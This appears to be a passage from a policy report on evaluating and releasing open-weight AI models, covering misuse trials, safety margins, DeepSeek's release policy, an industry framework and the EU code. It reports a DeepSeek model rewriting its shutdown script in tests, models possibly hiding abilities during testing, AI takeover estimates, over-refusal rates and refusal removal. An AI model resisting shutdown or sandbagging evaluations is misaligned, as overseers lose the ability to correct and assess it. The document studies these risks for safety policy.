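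Another trial like Active Site's would be the most direct way to measure the change, but trials are slow. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors says it cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. This works if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a bad result, and the proposal explicitly excludes irreversible releases. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer would have to wait for the trial's results or leave a safety margin for what they might show.

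### Obstacles outside the model

Many biological attacks would require the attacker to order DNA from a company, and companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences. AI could help an attacker disguise a sequence by redesigning a protein so that its genetic code looks different. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated screening programs on short pieces of such redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, and upgrades improved the other two.

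These results are encouraging for screening, but they don't cover orders from companies that do not screen. A country that required all suppliers to screen could reduce the risk from an open-weight model without changing the model's score on any test. A developer therefore cannot assume that a given score means the same risk everywhere.

Researchers have had to rely on people's judgement to connect laboratory skill to outbreaks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before they learned Active Site's result, and 65 of them again afterwards. Respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did.

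The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When they imagined a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the forecast risk, which seems reasonable because novices are only one possible source of outbreaks and laboratory success is only one of the steps. But the forecast is an opinion, and the same people had badly overestimated the actual trial result.

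### Hacking, and the balance between attack and defence

RAND ran a comparable hacking trial for AISI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with help from AI models that included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Uplift on complete attacks was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five points for people with technical experience.

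Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests to get an answer. An attacker using a downloaded model with its refusals removed would not have lost that time. The trial also measured how much AI helped people do the work themselves, but some newer models can do it alone. Kimi K3 once completed AISI's 32-step network attack without human help. For models like that, how well the model works unattended matters more than how much a novice learns from it.

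Defenders can use the same hacking abilities as attackers, so a high hacking score is not enough to tell which side gains more. Both sides want to find flaws, but an attacker then has to write an exploit, while a defender has to write a fix and get people to install it. Suppose both find a flaw on the same day, the attacker needs three days to write an exploit, and a typical user installs the fix after 30 days. The user is exposed for 27 days. If a model saves each side two days, the exposure is still 27 days, but if it also finds ten times as many flaws, users are exposed ten times as often.

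Time can also favour defenders, because fixes last and a program that defenders have searched thoroughly has fewer flaws left for attackers to find. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more therefore depends on who gets the model first and how quickly users install updates. In biology, a faster model helps defenders less, because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

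The largest figures for defensive use in 2026 come from models whose weights were not public at the time. Defenders found thousands of flaws with GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published its weights, and thousands more with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. These figures show that capable models help defenders, but not that defenders needed the weights. Open weights could most help organisations that may not send private code to an outside company, and small software projects that cannot get into any restricted programme. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to count the flaws that these groups fixed with a downloaded model and could not have found otherwise.

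### Harms that biology and hacking tests leave out

Some harms, such as fraud, need volume or a willing assistant more than they need expert skill. If a personalised scam message brings in 50 cents on average and costs $2 of somebody's time to write, it loses money. If a model writes it for one cent, the fraudster makes 49 cents a message, or $490,000 from a million messages. Language models have been able to write a convincing email for years, so a test of peak ability would show little change when a cheaper model came out. Reported losses, police records and the prices criminals charge one another would be more useful evidence.

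Sexual images of real people made without their consent cause harm even when their quality is mediocre, and danger thresholds for biology or hacking don't apply to them. The added risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in open image models came largely from ease of use. Unlike capability tests, reports from victims and from the sites that host such images can show how common the abuse is.

There is some direct evidence on extremist use. In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot test in which his team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests that models answered rose from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of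 requests about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as operational security. Two model versions that other people had modified to remove refusals answered 89% and 100% of requests.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list and asked a single question at a time. It tested whether models would comply, which is little evidence of whether terrorists would use the answers. On that question, Hadley cites a record of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The record does not show how many of those people would have died without that help. Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools. Hadley replies that a model without refusals, running on a private computer, is cheap and simple.

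Accidents in modified copies are even harder to anticipate, because the copies do not exist when the developer runs its tests. Somebody may weaken a model's refusals by accident, or produce a model that gives dangerous advice without being asked, as Jinx sometimes did. Researchers can test popular modified versions once they appear, but they cannot easily find out what happens on private machines, since nobody has to report an accident and the original developer receives no records.

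### Can evaluations measure benefits?

Supporters of open weights claim many benefits. Hadley, who worries about misuse, lists cost, privacy, compliance with regulations, and control. He adds that countries that will never build a leading laboratory can run capable models on their own computers under their own laws. Others emphasise research, defence and competition. Tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure any of these benefits, so a model with a low score in virology could be excellent at translation or useless for every task.

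Ordinary benchmarks and user trials can measure how useful a model is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that uplift applies to beneficial abilities as well as harmful ones. Active Site's result for growing cells is an example, because a student who learns to grow cells sooner has benefited, whatever the result implies about attackers.

But the benefit of publishing a model's weights depends on how much more people can do with the weights than they could without them, as the table suggests. If a hosted version would serve people equally well, publication adds nothing for them, however useful the model is.

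| Claimed benefit | Something researchers could measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Research access | Findings that depended on changing or inspecting the model | Hosted fine-tuning, or an older open-weight model |
| Defence | Flaws fixed before attackers used them | Hosted or restricted access for defenders |
| Privacy | Useful work on data that may not leave the building | A smaller model on the same computers |
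| Competition | Prices and number of suppliers after a release | The trend before it |
| Spread of power | Who can run and adapt capable models, and where | A market in which a few companies control access |

Researchers could measure the first four fairly directly, though one release's contribution is hard to isolate when another follows within weeks. The last also requires a judgement about how valuable it is for power to be more widely spread, and people who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about that.

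A small test of research access shows how tricky the comparison can be. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a scientist's blog, reports models' responses to a question about removing human DNA from medical samples. An expert colleague gave the answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% each, and Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The test had only one question, and the same person wrote it and graded the answers. The scientist used the open models through a hosting service, so their advantage came more from their willingness to answer than from access to the weights, although published weights let other companies offer such a service.

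Refusing legitimate questions makes a model less useful, and developers can measure how often it happens. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but also fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. Both legitimate users and attackers can remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded.

### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate

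Ryan Greenblatt, who led the first password-locking experiments, tried to weigh the harms and benefits in a 2025 essay. He estimated that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping such models closed behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly event. He put the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and guessed that the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

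An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics to be deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt stressed how uncertain the figure is. It depends on how many people would try, and he thought one well-publicised attack might inspire more attempts.

Valuing each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include wider economic damage, puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that ordinary benefits could match this, because open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if kept closed.

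He still concluded that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he thought open weights reduce the risk that AI systems will take control from humanity. In his view, they do this by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of people killed by this and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20%.

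With about eight billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Cutting that by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of the estimated harm. Somebody who expects AI to kill 0.01% of people, or 800,000, would need a cut of one part in eight to save as many. These two people could agree about a model's biology scores and reach opposite conclusions about releasing it.

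| Input | Greenblatt's figure | Can a model evaluation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model significantly helps amateurs | Assumed | Partly, with help from human trials |
| Added yearly chance of a COVID-scale pandemic | Somewhat over 0.1 points | No |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | About 30 million | No |
| Economic cost per death | $1–10 million | No |
| Chance of an AI takeover | About 30% | No |
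| How much open weights reduce that chance | No figure | No |

The missing figure in the last row is the most serious weakness, because the conclusion depends on it. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the full-sized DeepSeek models, working mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the large ones closed without losing much research. Casper and colleagues give more credit to DeepSeek-R1's release. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access.

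Releasing weights could also increase the risk of a takeover. Greenblatt acknowledged that it might help more people develop stronger AI. A dangerous model could also hide its abilities during testing and then spread beyond anyone's control. Greenblatt thought open release would probably become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

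Other readers questioned the estimate of deaths. One pointed out that terrorists could already do far more damage with simple methods than they do, which suggests that few of them are trying to kill as many people as possible. Another thought that an added risk of 0.1 percentage points was too low. The survey by Parry and colleagues offers a loose comparison. In its hypothetical scenario, a fivefold uplift raised the yearly risk of a major outbreak by 0.4 percentage points. That would mean 120,000 expected deaths a year if each outbreak killed 30 million people, which is close to Greenblatt's figure, but only 400 if each killed 100,000.

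Better numbers would not remove the moral objection that the people who die in a pandemic have not agreed to bear that risk in exchange for a possible reduction in a later one. Greenblatt thought the benefits of such a release were probably larger than the harms, but he did not campaign for it and called it "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate outside body made the decision.

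## Safety margins and rules for release

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model's weights based on uncertain measurements. One way to do this is to keep a safety margin, a gap between the model's measured capability and the danger threshold. The margin allows for what the tests may have missed and what attackers may learn to do later.

### A worked margin

Suppose experts put the danger threshold on a hacking test, *h*, at 75, and the model's best score after fine-tuning, *t*, is 60. The margin is 15 points. If the developer expects better methods to add 10 points within two years, and calls this gain *g*, it has

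*h* − *t* − *g* = 75 − 60 − 10 = 5

points left, and can publish. If it expects a gain of 20 points, the result is −5, and it should keep the weights private. The model and its test score are the same in both cases. The decision depends entirely on a forecast.

The two-year period is also a choice. A margin of 15 points lasts three years if scores rise by five points a year, and 18 months if they rise by ten. Copies of the weights may circulate for longer than the margin lasts.

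An expected gain is an average, so the actual gain may be larger. If the forecast of 10 points has a standard deviation of 5 and follows a normal distribution, there is a 16% chance that the gain exceeds the 15-point margin. If the experts' threshold estimate of 75 also has a standard deviation of 5, and the two errors are independent, the chance of crossing the threshold rises to about 24%. To reduce it to 5%, the developer would need a margin of about 22 points, so it could publish only if the model scored 53 or less.

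Past experiments give such a wide range for *g* that a developer free to choose among them can justify almost any margin. Specialist biology training raised gpt-oss's score by less than five points beyond what OpenAI had gained by removing refusals and adding a browser. New scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows by 66 points.

Retesting old open-weight models would give a better estimate of the margin needed. Their weights have not changed, so evaluators could repeat the release-day tests with current tools and fine-tuning methods and see how far the scores have risen. Suppose they did this for five models and found two-year gains of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 24 points. The average gain is 11 points, but a 15-point margin would have been too small for one of the five. Such a study would base the margin on measured gains instead of a guess, though it would miss methods that attackers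 keep secret, and newer models may gain more than older ones did.

### DeepSeek's three levels

In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised DeepSeek for releasing its open-weight model V3.2 with no apparent safety tests beforehand. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published the same month, listed twelve companies that had published frontier AI safety policies, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek published its own policy, as a 12-page summary, on 3 December 2026.

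The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reports that loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, or resist changes to their goals. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, then assigns it a level. A model with unremarkable overall scores can therefore get the highest level for cyberattacks.

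| Level | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to the company's "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes; safeguards, preferably ones that survive release; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
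| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which the company records internally |

DeepSeek approves hosting and weight publication separately. Before it publishes any model's weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its own service. In Concordia AI's November 2026 evaluation of a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The reported tests did not include fine-tuned versions.

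If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

The levels depend on what other companies have released, which creates a gap at L1. Suppose the danger threshold is 75 and the strongest open-weight model scores 78. A new DeepSeek model that scores 77 is L1, so it needs no red-line analysis even though it is above the threshold. Publishing it may add little risk, but DeepSeek would not have to assess the total risk.

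The requirement for a margin may also apply less often than it seems to. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, so even the best of them will often be L2, where DeepSeek must analyse the red lines but does not have to show a margin. Some models will be hard to classify. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. If Mythos 5 were the reference model, GLM-5.3 would be L3 for finding flaws and L2 for exploiting them.

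The number of DeepSeek's models that count as L3 also depends on how it tests the reference models. If it tests closed models through their public services, filters may lower those models' scores, and more of DeepSeek's models will count as L3, which errs on the side of caution. Fewer will count as L3 if it uses scores that rivals obtained with filters off.

The largest gap is the size of the margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists how to quantify the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve. DeepSeek does promise a model card with a summary of the test results and its reasons for each release. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin, but not how large it was or how much future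 improvement it was meant to cover.

DeepSeek's internal records are more detailed. For each harm, staff must record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain these are and why, and what the release adds by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative entry could reveal a series of small steps towards a dangerous level, but that helps only if the committee acts on it.

That committee has at least seven members, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek keeps its evaluators independent of the staff who manage releases, but both groups work for a company that has promised to keep publishing weights. 刘 doubts that such commitments will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

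### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework of recommendations for all developers of leading open-weight models. Its central rule is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Tse and colleagues give no figures, but if the threshold in the worked example fell from 75 to 65, the result would go from five points below the threshold to five points above it.

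Their threshold depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. This last factor means the same model could be acceptable in a country with good defences and unacceptable in one without them. It is hard to apply to open weights, which reach every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places that an attacker might target.

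Developers have reason to use both a fine-tuning test and a lower threshold. The test shows how capable a modified model could become, and the lower threshold accounts for the larger number of people who can use the model without monitoring.

Tse and colleagues want testers to measure what a "well-resourced actor" could extract from the weights, meaning someone with technical expertise, private data, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's. This standard is more demanding than OpenAI's, which assumes an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Tse and colleagues treat testing under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step, and call for audits with full access to the weights and internal activations. They also want developers to retest whenever they change the model's training, tools or release method.

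The results place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, so the developer should restrict the release or stage it.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line, so the developer suspends the release.

For a hosted model, yellow-zone safeguards would include checks on customers and filters on their requests. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that only safety training still applies once the weights are public, so the yellow zone is much harder to manage for open-weight models.

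They justify tampering tests by stating that input-output tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, while simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". The first claim is correct, but a tampering result is also a lower bound. If a model scores 30 with prompting and 60 after fine-tuning, its true maximum could still be 80.

A tampering result can serve as an upper bound for weaker attackers. In the unlearning experiments, for example, the score after fine-tuning was usually a good upper bound for people who could only send prompts. But the framework assumes an attacker with a developer's resources. If a developer tests for a few weeks and measures a score of 60, some of the 15-point margin is needed to cover what the tests missed. Calling 60 an upper bound for this attacker would treat the whole margin as spare.

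The framework leaves out loss-of-control risks because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes them worse than for closed models, though they intend to add them if the evidence changes. In Concordia AI's own test, the DeepSeek model interfered with its shutdown script over three times as often without filters, which is a reason to reconsider. A single artificial test is weak evidence of real danger, but DeepSeek thought the subject important enough to include in its policy.

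Z.ai is also one of the companies whose releases the framework would govern, so it has an interest in rules that permit most open releases and set no firm numbers. The framework presents GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice but does not mention that Z.ai had announced the timing before the trials began. Still, the framework recommends stricter testing than most developers have reported doing, which would be surprising if it served only Z.ai's interests.

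### The European Union's code of practice

Companies must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and can show that they do by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by other means. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency chapter unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The safety chapter covers every model in that category, so publishing the weights does not remove the duty to test.

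The safety chapter singles out four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is almost the same but omits radiological and nuclear risks. For each risk, companies have to write scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to elicit the model's full capabilities, and safeguards that fail. The first two correspond to *g* and the elicitation gap. A developer releasing open weights should assume that the safeguards will fail. The chapter requires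 an "appropriate" margin but does not set a number.

The code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and guard against both weak testing and deception by the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code's examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computing. The methods must also match what misusers could do, so a company that publishes a model's weights but tests it only with prompts will find it hard to comply.

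The code also requires independent outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the access they should get, which can include the model's activations, its probabilities for each word, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find some and failed. The second exception is risky for an open release because failing to find evaluators doesn't make the weights any safer.

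The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have models taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

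The Commission's resources are modest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and funding of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Commission could fine the developer of an open-weight model and stop it from offering further downloads, but could not recall existing copies. The power to evaluate a model is therefore most useful before the developer releases the weights, and a small unit may not be able to evaluate every model in time.

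### Who tests and who decides

| | DeepSeek's policy | Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff who are independent of the release team | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators |
| Access | The model without the service's filters | The weights and internal activations | Activations, probabilities, written reasoning and the least restricted version |
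| Attacker | Somebody who runs the weights without filters | Somebody with a developer's resources who modifies the weights | Realistic misusers in each risk scenario |
| Margin | Required at L3; no stated size | Lower thresholds for open weights; no figures | Required; "appropriate" size |
| Who decides | An internal committee, for L2 and L3 | The developer | The developer, subject to the Commission's powers |

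Of the three, the framework assumes the strongest attacker, and the EU code does the most to involve people outside the company. DeepSeek's policy is narrower, but it is the only one in which a developer commits to withholding weights unless it can document a safety margin.

All three let the developer choose the size of the margin. In the worked example, a company that forecast a gain of 10 points could publish under any of them, but a company with the same model that forecast 20 could not. Rules could make the margin harder to manipulate by requiring the developer to state the threshold, the attacker's budget, the period and the expected gain before testing begins. Outsiders could then dispute the forecast and later compare it with what happened.

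### Releasing in stages

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer collect more evidence before making an irreversible choice. It might start with a few outside testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, then let approved users download the weights, and finally publish them for everyone. Tse and colleagues argue that the intermediate stages preserve many of the benefits of openness. During the hosted stage, the developer still sees how people use the model and can withdraw it.

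Far more people use the model in the hosted stage than in a test team. They will try prompts and tools that the testers did not think of, and some will try to get past the safeguards. The developer can also offer fine-tuning as a service, as Thinking Machines does for its models. Outsiders can then show how much extra training adds to the model's capabilities while the weights are still private.

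Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability the first tests missed, and a 40% chance that the hosted stage would reveal such an ability if it exists. If the developer is willing to cancel the release when that happens, the delay prevents a dangerous release in 2% of cases. If such a release would do $10 billion of harm, the delay is worth $200 million on average, which the developer can weigh against what users lose by waiting.

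If no problems appear during this stage, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 3% (0.03/0.98). Staging reduces the risk, but a few weeks without problems are only moderate evidence of safety.

Results from the hosted stage are weak evidence partly because attackers will use a different version of the model. The hosted version's filters block some misuse, and customers know that the company may be watching. Somebody planning a serious attack has good reason to wait for the weights, especially if the developer has announced a release date. The hosted stage also can't show what people will do with months of private fine-tuning, methods not yet invented, or training data from closed models that don't exist yet.

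Controlled downloads would let approved researchers make their own modifications, which is the closest test of an open release. But any recipient could leak the weights. If 200 people receive them and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. The release may become irreversible before the developer has formally published anything, so the developer should have its safety margin in place before it sends out the first copies.
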